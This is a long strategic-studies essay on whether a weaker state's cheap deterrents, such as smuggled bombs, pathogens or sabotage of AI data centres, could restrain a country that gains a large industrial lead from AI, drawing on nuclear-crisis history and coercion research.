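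Russia's experience with COVID-19 suggests that a government might struggle to protect its own people from a pathogen it released, even if it had a vaccine. In August 2020 Russia became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine for general use, but many Russians refused to take it. The World Health Organization estimated that Russia had about 1.07 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, compared with about 930,000 in the United States. Russia has less than half as many people, so its rate of excess deaths was more than twice as high. A contagious weapon could easily do more harm to a poorer country that released it than to a rich one that was ready for it, which makes the threat to use it hard to believe.

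A biological weapon designed to harm only one nation would spare many of its intended victims and kill many other people, including some of its owner's citizens, because roughly 85% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only the rest lies between them.

A leader could protect only itself much more easily, but it would have to consider how its preparations looked from abroad. Koblentz warns that other states may see a large defensive programme as cover for an offensive one or as preparation for an attack, and may start or continue programmes of their own in response. Vaccinating a whole nation against an obscure disease would look particularly threatening. Cleaner air and hospital monitoring would alarm rivals less, because they also reduce influenza and every country has a reason to want them.

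## Defending against every route at once

A leader that wanted to be safe from a desperate great power would have to guard against missiles, aircraft, disease, cyberattacks, and weapons smuggled through its ports or across its land borders at the same time. It would need different defenses for different routes, such as interceptors for missiles and filtered air for disease. Its rival would need only one route to work. The claim that the leader cannot stop every weapon is therefore strongest when it covers all the routes together.

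Some routes also need more than one kind of defence. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021) explains that systems built to stop ballistic missile warheads high above the atmosphere are poorly suited to stopping cruise missiles, which fly close to the ground. The office's 2026 design for a national missile defence has four layers of interceptors, from satellites down to 35 regional sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Even so, no air defence can protect the entire country all the time, according to Tom Karako, a missile defence expert in Washington cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

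### The odds of holding every route

The earlier formula for leakage dealt with many weapons on one route. For several routes, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that each lets nothing through when the rival attacks it. If the defences fail independently, the chance that all three hold is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

With a 95% chance on each route, this comes to about 86%. The percentages in the table are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

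| Chance that each route holds | All of 3 routes hold | All of 6 routes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

To have a 95% chance of blocking six routes, the leader would need a more than 99% chance of blocking each one. This standard is hard to meet because blocking a route means stopping everything the rival sends along it. A defence that stops each missile 99% of the time would stop all the missiles in only 37% of 100-missile attacks.

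The table assumes the rival attacks every route, but the rival may do almost as well by attacking only the weakest. Suppose the defences on two routes each stop an attack 99% of the time, and the defence on a third stops one 80% of the time. An attack on all three has about a 22% chance of getting through on at least one route, and an attack on the weakest alone has a 20% chance. Even if the leader made the two strong defences perfect, the rival's chance would still be 20%. The leader therefore gains little from spending more on defences that already work well until it has improved the weaker ones.

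The rival has to know which defence is weakest, however, and it cannot easily find out without attacking. A leader could add to this uncertainty by keeping quiet about what its defences can do, but to convince the rival that an attack would fail, it has to reveal some of what they can do.

The routes are also less independent than the formula assumes. Computer networks run many of the other defences, so one serious network failure could weaken the defences against several routes at once.

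### Paying for routes the rival never uses

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the leader must spend 10 units to stop one unit of attack on one route, 5 on another and 3 on a third, and that the trailing power has one unit to spend. If the leader sees where that unit is going in time to respond, it spends at most 10. Otherwise, it has to prepare for the whole unit on every route, which takes 18.

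In models of terrorism, the defender is often in the more expensive position. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Bier, 2012) builds on a game in which the defender commits resources first, without knowing exactly what the attacker wants, and the attacker then chooses a target. This fits defences that take years to build, but it fits less well if the attacker also needs years to change its plans, as a state would if it had to start a new weapons programme. A leader whose factories could respond faster than its rival could switch would be able to wait for the rival's choice before building defences, and its cost would fall from 18 towards 10. An industrial explosion would therefore help the leader by speeding up its response as well as by making it richer.

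The rival can raise the leader's defence costs again by bluffing. Spreading a rumour of a new programme costs very little, and the leader may have to pay for a defence even if the programme doesn't exist.

The defender also pays fixed costs, such as scanning all trade. Missile defence has large fixed costs too. The Congressional Budget Office attributes just over $1 trillion of its $1.2 trillion estimate to acquisition, and most of that would be spent before the system fired at a missile.

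The next table adds fixed costs of 30 units to the example. It assumes that both countries spend the same share of their output on this contest and that the rival spends its whole budget of one unit on the attack. A leader with an economy ten times as large then has ten units to spend.

| Leader's economy, compared with the rival's | Share of budget if it sees the rival's choice | Share if it covers every route | Share with fixed costs as well |
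|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100% | 180% | 480% |
| 100 times | 10% | 18% | 48% |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

A leader with a tenfold advantage has barely enough resources to defend itself if it knows which kind of attack to expect, and too few if it doesn't. With a hundredfold advantage, it can defend against every kind at once, but doing so takes a large share of its resources. With a thousandfold advantage, that share is so small that it hardly matters.

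The last column probably understates what a very rich leader would have to spend, because a larger economy has more cargo to scan and more buildings to protect. If fixed costs grew in proportion to the economy, from 30 units at a hundredfold lead to 300 at a thousandfold lead, the total at a thousandfold lead would take 32% of the leader's budget instead of 4.8%.

Some of these costs overlap, though, so adding up the cost of defending against each route can overstate the total. One network of satellites and command centres can serve several defences. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Guetlein of the Golden Dome programme said in March 2026 that he was keeping costs down partly by reusing existing communications equipment. Other defences are useful even if no attack comes. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) treats these as a separate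 case in his theory of how to divide a defence budget. His example is a public health system that must deal with both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. A government that would have paid for cleaner air anyway to reduce influenza should count little of that cost as defence.

Existing estimates suggest that the United States could already afford a partial version of these defences. CBO estimated that a national defence against cruise missiles would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years. Adding the higher figure to $1.2 trillion for missile defence, $12 billion for scanning cargo and more than $220 billion for respirators, filters and hospital monitoring gives about $1.6 trillion. Over 20 years that is $80 billion a year, or about a quarter of 1% of current American output. This excludes land borders, computer networks and the upkeep of the filters, but even several times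 as much would be affordable. The more serious problem is that the $1.2 trillion missile defence could engage only ten long-range missiles at once.

### Time, physics and open borders

A leader is exposed until its slowest defence programme is finished, and large programmes often run late. If six programmes each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all six do is 26%. More money can pay for a backup design, but it can't make a vaccine trial show long-term effects in a week.

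Nor can money change how far an interceptor travels before a missile's engines burn out. It can only buy more interceptors.

Openness is a different sort of limit, because the leader could give it up but might not want to. More than a million people enter the United States through official crossings on a typical day. A check that wrongly flagged one traveller in 1,000 would stop over 1,000 innocent people daily. Robots could carry out the extra inspections, but travellers would still lose time. A less sensitive check would stop fewer innocent people but miss more real threats.

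New Zealand shut out most foreigners in March 2020 in response to COVID-19, which helped keep deaths below normal that year. The policy also separated families and stopped nearly all foreign tourism, and the country did not fully reopen until the middle of 2022. New Zealand is a remote island state, and it expected the emergency to end. A country leading in AI and protecting itself from a permanent rival would have to keep its restrictions indefinitely, or impose them whenever relations became dangerous and risk acting too late.

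### Stopping weapons before they set out

If guarding each route separately is wasteful, the leader might do better to stop attacks at their source. Powell distinguishes between spending that protects a single site and spending on border defence, intelligence or operations against the attackers, which protects every site if it succeeds. The same distinction applies to routes. Suppose again that the defences on three routes each have a 5% chance of failing, and that the leader can stop four fifths of attacks before they leave the rival's territory, whichever route they would have taken. The chance of failure on each route falls to 1%, and the chance that all three defences hold rises from 86% to 97%.

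This has the best return of any of these examples, but it depends on finding the weapons. Intelligence on secret programmes has been wrong in both directions. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet biological programme for most of the Cold War, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over stockpiles that inspectors never found. A false alarm about a nuclear-armed rival would do far more harm, because raiding or bombing its laboratories is an act of war. The rival might retaliate with its missiles or with weapons the leader had failed to find.

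Placing spies in the rival's government looks less violent. In the three-route example, a spy who revealed which route the rival had chosen would save the leader at least 8 of its 18 units. Spies can also make a crisis less dangerous. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, reported in the early 1980s that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack by NATO, and his reports helped persuade Western governments to be more careful.

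But a leader has to trust the spy enough to leave some routes lightly guarded. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled virtually all of Germany's agents in Britain and used them to mislead Hitler's commanders about the Normandy landings. Germany would have been better off with no agents at all. An AI leader could compare a spy's report with far more intercepted messages than German intelligence had, but its rival would also have AI to help it fake convincing messages. And if the rival's rulers learned that the leader could read their orders, they might expect an attack and give local commanders permission to launch.

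### Watching everyone

Someone inside the leader's borders has to handle a weapon that arrives covertly, so the leader could try to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which every person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. At the same price, the United States could watch its own population for about $48 billion a year, compared with an average of $60 billion a year for the missile defence in CBO's estimate.

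Bostrom has in mind a future in which a few individuals could easily destroy cities, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much when the danger comes from states. Surveillance would not stop missiles, though it might make arms treaties easier to check. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments with strong control over their own populations, which let them tax, conscript and persuade people more effectively. Domestic surveillance might therefore make a conflict between great powers worse.

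Accuracy is another problem, because real agents would be so rare. Suppose a system watches 340 million Americans, catches all ten foreign agents in the country, and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would accuse 34,000 innocent people to find the ten, or 3,400 for every agent. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few great cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Even by that harsh standard, the system would have to cut false accusations by a factor of 34. The leader could investigate people before arresting them, which would spare most of the innocent but also give the agents more time.

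The loss of liberty could easily be worse than the expense. Bostrom accepts that such a system could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online critique of his paper, emphasises these dangers. In an exchange with a reader, however, its author conceded that Bostrom presents protection from catastrophe as one consideration among several, not as a final verdict in favour of surveillance. Bostrom's case is strongest where the alternative is the repeated destruction of cities, and much weaker for a leading country that could avoid the danger by not trying to dominate its rival. Citizens of that country would be giving up their privacy so that their government could pursue supremacy abroad, and a future government could use the same cameras against its opponents.

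### Moving industry out of reach

The leader could arrange its economy so that the weapons did less damage, instead of trying to stop every one. China tried this in the 1960s. A military report in 1964 warned that 14 large cities held about 60% of the country's manufacturing, and Mao Zedong ordered a second industrial base deep in the interior. Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) describes this base as a huge self-sufficient area meant to serve as a strategic reserve if China were drawn into war. Planners scattered and hid the factories close to mountains and put some plants underground, including 20 power stations.

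Between 1964 and 1980 the region took about 39% of China's investment in basic industries and infrastructure. Remote sites needed their own roads, railways and power lines, and caverns needed reinforcement and ventilation. Relations with the United States improved in the 1970s, and from the 1980s many of the plants went bankrupt. No attack came, so nobody knows how well the scheme would have worked.

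Robots would make dispersal easier. China had to move millions of workers and their families, while an automated factory in a remote valley needs no houses or schools. But it would still need power, transport and parts from elsewhere, and the extra cost would slow the leader's growth. If scattered factories cost 50% more, an economy that would have doubled every year might double every 18 months. After five years it would have grown about tenfold instead of 32-fold, leaving its output about two thirds lower than it could have been.

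Dispersal also protects machines much better than people, because most citizens would still live in cities. A rival that saw the leader burying its factories might suspect that the leader was preparing for a war and expected to withstand retaliation. The United States had similar suspicions about Soviet civil defence in the 1970s.

A commenter on Davidson's Forethought essay argued that if the United States grew to produce 70% to 99% of world output, most of its industry would be in space. In that case, the commenter said, a nuclear attack on US territory 50 years after the intelligence explosion would hardly matter, because many Americans would live off the Earth and could annihilate a country such as North Korea in return.

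This may well be right about industry, given enough time, but it is much less convincing about people. Moving 340 million Americans at 100 per launch would take 3.4 million launches. At 100 launches a day, that is 93 years, and in 2025 the world made fewer than one orbital launch a day. If 1% of the population had moved, the trailing power could still threaten the other 99%. A government might decide that the survival of a few million citizens in space was enough, but it would have to tell everyone staying behind that it had made that choice.

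During those 50 years, a trailing power could watch the leader build an economy beyond its reach and would know roughly when its own threats would stop working. The leader's early factories in space would still depend on launch sites, fuel and spare parts from Earth, so the trailing power could act for a long time, and waiting would look worse every year. Building a complete shield on the ground would create the same temptation to act before it was finished.

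An incomplete defence creates a different danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Congressional Budget Office warned that the missile defence it assessed might deter small raids but encourage a large attack, since only a large one could get through.

### How much damage is too much

A very rich leading state could physically survive heavy losses of both industry and people. If its economy were 100 times the size of its rival's, it could lose nine tenths of its industry and still have ten times as much as the rival. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and still won. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn guessed that the United States could take one year to recover economically from a war that killed two million Americans, and ten years to recover from one that killed 20 million.

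Political leaders have used a very different standard for their own cities. Shapley's biography of Robert McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), records that during the Cuban crisis, when Kahn was at his most notorious and McNamara was US defence secretary, McNamara privately decided that one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. Later in the decade, his department planned to deter Moscow by being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Either he thought Soviet leaders cared far less about their people than he did about his, or he wanted a very wide margin of safety. A trailing power deciding how many weapons it needs would face the same uncertainty about how much damage would deter its rival.

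Bostrom counts civilisation as "devastated" if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by half or more for over a decade. In the United States, 15% of the population is about 51 million people, the death toll of some 850 explosions like the one in RAND's port scenario. The range between one explosion and 850 includes a great deal of damage that a country could survive but that almost no elected government would knowingly accept.

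However, a leader that would not accept the damage might still accept a risk of it. President Kennedy imposed the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis despite a risk of war that he later put at between one in three and even. A 14% chance of failing to stop everything is much smaller, so it might not deter a leader. But Kennedy was trying to remove missiles that he saw as a threat to his country. A leader that was already rich and safe would have much less reason to risk losing a city to gain more power, unless it was convinced that its rival would catch up.

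The number of deaths does not predict how a public will react either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and led the United States into two long wars. COVID-19 killed 400 times as many Americans, yet many voters soon wanted to move on. A country that had just lost a city might become more determined to fight, as the United States did after Pearl Harbor. That would not help the trailing power, whose threat works only on a government that is still deciding whether to take the risk.

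Such a government's decision would depend on who controls it. In 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. He may have been bluffing, and his later spending on hiding factories suggests he took the danger seriously. But a small group that ruled through obedient AI, with an automated army and no elections, might accept losses that would bring down a democratic government.

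## What a cheap deterrent can and cannot prevent

Even a weapon that was certain to get through would protect a trailing power only if the leading power believed it would be used. How believable the threat is depends on what the trailing power wants from it. Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop an opponent from doing something new, from *compellence*, which tries to make it give something up or stop what it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder, because people will risk more to keep what they have than to gain something, and because a government that gives way must do so publicly.

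A leader that demands territory has to compel its rival to hand it over, so the rival has the easier task of deterrence. But if the leader seizes the territory overnight, the rival has to compel the leader to withdraw, and the leader now has the easier task.

### Resolve and strength

A government that fires nuclear weapons at a nuclear power risks being destroyed in return, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. Schelling argued that governments can instead threaten to raise the risk of war. When two states in a crisis put their forces on alert and move troops, each step makes it more likely that an accident, a panic or a misread order will start a war that neither government has chosen. The government that can tolerate more of this risk wins. Robert Jervis concluded that once both sides can devastate each other, extra weapons add little and the outcome depends on how much each side cares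 about the dispute.

Suppose that backing down would cost a government s and that nuclear war would cost it d. It should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

s / d

If a leading power would lose 2 units of value by backing down in a crisis and 100 in a war, it should accept a risk of war of up to 2% to avoid backing down. A trailing power whose survival is at stake might lose 50 by backing down and the same 100 in a war, so it should accept a risk of up to 50%. The trailing power can therefore outlast the leader in a crisis even though it is weaker in every material respect.

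In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig also treats a crisis as a contest in risk-taking, but he argues that the state with the larger arsenal can run more risk because it would suffer less in a war. If strikes and defences cut the leader's losses from 100 to 4, the risk it should accept rises from 2% to 50%, the same as the trailing power's. A smuggled bomb or a pathogen would raise the leader's losses again and so reduce the risk it should accept.

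Kroenig tested his theory on 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, and found that the state with more warheads tended to win. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) reran his analysis and found that a coding mistake had made the result look more certain than it was. In the original, a pattern that strong had about a 0.3% chance of appearing if superiority made no difference. Correcting the mistake raised the chance to 4%, and a method better suited to so few cases raised it to 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The result also disappeared when Britain and France were left out, since both were American allies and hardly acted separately from the United States.

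In the same data, Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second strike, although they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. The dispute matters less for a contest with an AI leader than for today's arms policy, because a trailing power that lost its second strike would be worse off on either account.

### How often nuclear powers get their way

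In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are exceptionally poor tools of compellence. They collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of force. A threat counted as successful if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. They made the full case in a 2017 book, which George Perkovich reviewed in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (2017).

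| Challenger | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| State with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| State without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear state facing a target without nuclear weapons | 16% |

The nuclear states succeeded in ten of 50 attempts, or 20%, compared with 32% for other states. With so few cases, the gap could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that nuclear weapons did not visibly help. Three of the ten successes came from one event, in which the United States, Britain and France each threatened Serbia over its artillery around Sarajevo. Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked at 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Nuclear states won concessions in 35% of their disputes and other states in 36%.

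They attribute the results partly to the limited uses of nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a bad way to capture land or free hostages, and a strong state can usually make a more believable threat with conventional forces. A state that used the bomb for gain would also turn much of the world against itself.

The main criticism concerns *selection*, the way cases get into the data. If a state is obviously strong, weak opponents may give in before it threatens anyone, so the recorded threats are mostly against unusually stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that conventional strength made no difference to whether threats succeeded either, and defended this result by arguing that theories of bargaining predict it. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva replied that the same argument undermines their conclusion about nuclear weapons. An AI leader might likewise get much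 of what it wanted without making a threat that would appear in the data.

Most of the 210 cases did not involve nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon. They judged three to be plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to treat 30% as a precise success rate, but they suggest that such threats sometimes work, particularly when the state making them cares a great deal about the outcome.

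### What three weaker states could resist

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the bomb had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich notes that he never made one. The nuclear monopoly did not bring domination. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe. A leader with an automated army would have neither weakness.

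North Korea's record shows the limits of a small arsenal more clearly. Nobody has invaded it, but its artillery could hit Seoul before it had nuclear weapons, and fear of a second Korean war helped dissuade the United States from bombing its reactor in 1994. The bomb has therefore added to an existing deterrent. It has been a poor tool for extracting concessions. In 2013 Kim Jong Un threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the United Nations lifted its sanctions and the United States and South Korea cut back their exercises. The sanctions stayed and later became much tighter.

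Russia has far more warheads than North Korea, but its warnings over Ukraine have had mixed results. They helped keep NATO from sending troops to fight or closing the airspace over Ukraine. They also slowed Western deliveries of tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles, though most of these eventually arrived. They did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from striking bombers and oil refineries deep inside Russia, or from sending troops across the border in August 2024 and holding part of the Kursk region for months.

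Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons at any time, but the Ukrainians judged that it would not use them over raids that did not threaten the Russian state. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose if it was wrong than a secure country leading in AI would. The raids are good evidence that a large arsenal does not protect everything its owner values, or even all of its own territory.

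### A deterrent that the rival has never heard of

Missiles can deter because a state can show that it has them without showing where they are. This is harder with a weapon that survives only if it stays secret. The leading power has no reason to hold back unless it knows about the weapon, but once the trailing power reveals that it has one, the leader will start searching for it.

Brendan Green and Austin Long studied this choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), using evidence from the Cold War. They argue that a state can reveal a capability without losing much if its rival can't easily counter it, or if the state has other means of doing the same job. A smuggled bomb fits neither condition well. The leader can respond by searching for it, and a state would resort to smuggling only if it had lost confidence in its missiles, so it would have little else to fall back on.

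In the earlier example, the leader had a 2% chance of finding each of ten hidden devices in a year, or about an 18% chance of finding at least one. If an announcement raised the chance for each device to 10%, the leader would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one within a year. But after five years about six of the ten would still be in place on average, so even a much better search need not destroy the deterrent. The greater danger is that the announcement would not deter the leader at all. The leader could well demand the removal of every device by a fixed date, as Kennedy demanded the removal of the Cuban missiles, and prepare to attack if the trailing power refused.

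A trailing power could be vague about its weapons. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours have long assumed that it does. This works because Israel's weapons are on its own territory and foreign governments have good independent evidence of them. A vague hint about devices in the leader's ports would be much easier to dismiss, especially from a government with strong reasons to bluff.

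A trailing power could also wait and reveal its weapons in the middle of a crisis. Downes and Glaser think that surprise can make a nuclear threat more effective, because the target did not account for the threat when it decided to enter the confrontation. Their example is Japan, which learned of the atomic bomb when one destroyed Hiroshima. But they expect surprise to help a state that can do much more nuclear damage than its opponent, and a trailing power with a few hidden devices could do less.

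Some secret weapons serve a purpose other than deterrence. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, its system for ensuring retaliation, even though a system can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about it. One explanation is that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who had less need to launch on a doubtful warning if they trusted that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. A trailing power might hide a few weapons to reassure its own leaders, but those weapons would not restrain the leading power.

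### Four demands

The value of a cheap deterrent depends on what the leader demands. The table gives illustrative figures for the highest risk of nuclear war each side would accept over four increasingly serious demands.

| The leader's demand | Trailing power, to refuse | Leader, to insist |
|---|---|---|
| A trade concession | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A disputed territory | 5% | 2% |
| Disarmament | 40% | 10% |
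| Surrender | 80% | 20% |

Suppose the leader first demands that its AI companies be free to sell in the trailing power's market. A threat to kill millions of people over this would not be credible, because any government would rather open its market than die. The trailing power would have to rely on ordinary economic weapons, which can work between countries that need each other. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are essential for many magnets and motors, and the United States soon agreed to a truce in their trade war. A self-sufficient leader would be much harder to hurt this way.

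Next the leader demands a disputed group of islands. A deliberate nuclear attack on the leader's cities would still be far out of proportion to the loss. But the trailing power could station troops on the islands and put its missiles on alert, so that an invasion carried some chance of nuclear war. Missiles and troops suit this strategy because a government can raise or lower the danger in steps. A bomb hidden in a port can only stay where it is or go off, and a contagious disease is even less suitable because no one can release a little of it as a warning. The cheap weapons are therefore least useful in the medium-sized disputes that great powers most often have.

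Britain's experience shows that an arsenal may be of little use in such disputes. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and it refused to leave until British troops defeated it. Argentina seems to have assumed, correctly, that Britain would not use nuclear weapons over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

A demand for disarmament is different, because the trailing power would be giving up its means of refusing everything else. It might give up the weapons if it trusted the leading power, but recent history gives it little reason to. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for promises from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. A government that remembered these cases would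 treat disarmament as almost the same as surrender. It could credibly threaten to fight, and the leading power would have to consider whether searching for hidden weapons would set off the attack it was trying to prevent.

The threat to retaliate is most believable when the leader demands surrender, but even then the weaker state might not carry it out. If the leader has already invaded and won, retaliation can't save the state and would end any chance of decent treatment for the survivors. A clever leader would offer generous terms, such as personal safety for the ruling family, local self-government and a higher standard of living. Officers ordered to retaliate might then prefer to live. In 1945 Japan's government accepted defeat while it still had millions of soldiers, after the Americans had hinted that the emperor could stay. Rulers who expected a trial and execution would have much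 less to lose by retaliating.

### Pressure that never crosses a line

A leader that understood this would avoid large demands and make many small ones. Suppose it takes what it wants in 20 steps, and the trailing power considers each one only a twentieth as bad as full surrender. By the figures in the table, the trailing power would accept a risk of at most 4% to resist any one step, yet by the end it would have lost everything. The leader's total risk also grows with each step. If each has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A leader that stopped after five steps would face a risk of about 10%.

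*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that one nuclear power can coerce another with conventional force only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to win while limiting where it fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the fighting lasts. It also needs a strong second strike, so that the loser does not dare to answer with nuclear weapons. If both conditions hold, the loser has to choose between accepting a limited defeat and starting a nuclear war that would be far worse.

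India kept to such limits in 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Indian forces drove them back without crossing the line, although this slowed the fighting and increased Indian casualties. In May 2025 India went further and struck air bases in Pakistan itself with missiles. After four days the two countries agreed on a ceasefire, and neither had used nuclear weapons.

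*Threading the Needle* concludes that this kind of coercion should rarely be possible, because the same limits that make an operation safe also make it harder to win. An industrial lead would make such limited operations easier to win. A leading power with vast numbers of precise drones could take an island in a day without attacking the mainland or any base that the trailing power's nuclear forces depended on. The trailing power could respond by declaring that it would use nuclear weapons early, as Pakistan has done, and by mixing its nuclear and conventional forces so that the leading power couldn't safely attack either, but both measures would make accidental war more likely.

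Past experience gives the trailing power some reason for hope. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that states became more inclined to challenge borders or escalate disputes after acquiring nuclear weapons, though they allowed that Russia's actions in Ukraine might be an exception. But no state in their data had a tenth of the conventional advantage a leader might have after an industrial explosion.

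Growth without aggression is the hardest to stop, because demanding that the leader stop growing is the least promising form of compellence. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then fell apart in 1991. The warheads may well have kept foreign armies out, but they did nothing about a failing economy or republics that wanted to leave. The same could happen to a trailing power with a working deterrent if its best engineers emigrated and its neighbours signed treaties with the leader.

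### Why a trailing power might strike early

A threat that works today may not work in five years, so the trailing power also has to think about timing. Robert Powell explained in 2006 why two rational states might fight even if both knew exactly how strong the other was. If power is shifting quickly, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

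Suppose two countries divide an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning control of the whole income, but the war destroys a fifth of it. The trailing power can expect half of 80, which is 40 a year, or 400 over the ten years. After the first year, its chance of winning drops to 5%, so it can expect only 4 a year from fighting.

If the trailing power waits, the leader could give it the entire 100 in the first year to avoid a war. From the second year on, the leader would need to offer no more than 4 a year. Waiting therefore brings the trailing power at most 136, so it fights, even though a promise of 45 a year would have left both countries better off than a war.

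If war would destroy 90% of the income instead of 20%, fighting now would bring the trailing power only 50 over the ten years, while waiting could bring up to 104. Nuclear weapons therefore make an all-out preventive war unattractive even to a state in steep decline. Such a state is most tempted to act if it believes a small action would stop the leader's rise.

Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon. The United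 States also did not attack China as the Chinese economy grew from a small fraction of the size of its own to a comparable size. This record suggests that preventive war against a nuclear power is unlikely, though no government has yet faced a rival that might soon be able to disarm it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that those who want their country to race for superintelligence cannot dismiss the danger that rivals will attack first. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals that understood this would have good reason to attack. A country could race safely only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals either didn't understand the stakes or thought they could win the race themselves. This argument best fits a sudden breakthrough. An industrial lead takes years to build, so the trailing power has more time to act, but there is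 no single moment when it must.

### Deterring the lead itself

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. A state would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a rival's model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling systems, and then bomb the data centres. It could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

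They consider a large project very hard to protect. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, agree on which projects count as a bid for dominance, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

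Sabotage appeals to a trailing power because it is a small threat, and the power does not have to convince anyone that it would kill millions of people and be destroyed in return. By the reasoning of *Threading the Needle*, the trailing power could carry out limited sabotage while its nuclear weapons discourage the leader from hitting back too hard. A cheap deterrent might then be more useful as cover for sabotage than as a threat in its own right. But the deterrent has to be in place before the sabotage begins, and a weapon the leader doesn't know about can't provide that cover.

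Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that the threat would be unstable because states could not see each other's projects clearly enough or count on sabotage working. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly which training run would lead to superintelligence, so a nervous rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

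Sabotage also only delays the leader. If an attack sets the leader back by six months and the leader learns from it how to protect itself, the next attack will be harder to carry out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades and see it as a period for negotiating inspections. The attacker also runs a serious risk, because the leader might treat the bombing of a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars as the start of a war.

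The proposal suits a race for superintelligence better than an industrial lead. A few giant data centres make good targets, but an industrial explosion would spread robots over thousands of factories, and a country can't secretly sabotage a whole economy. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which one state gets its way almost everywhere but its rivals' nuclear weapons still work. A trailing power could justify a dangerous attack to prevent a strategic monopoly. A large industrial lead more closely resembles subnuclear dominance, and the trailing power would find it harder to say when its rival's growth had become intolerable.

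### Can the leader reassure its rival?

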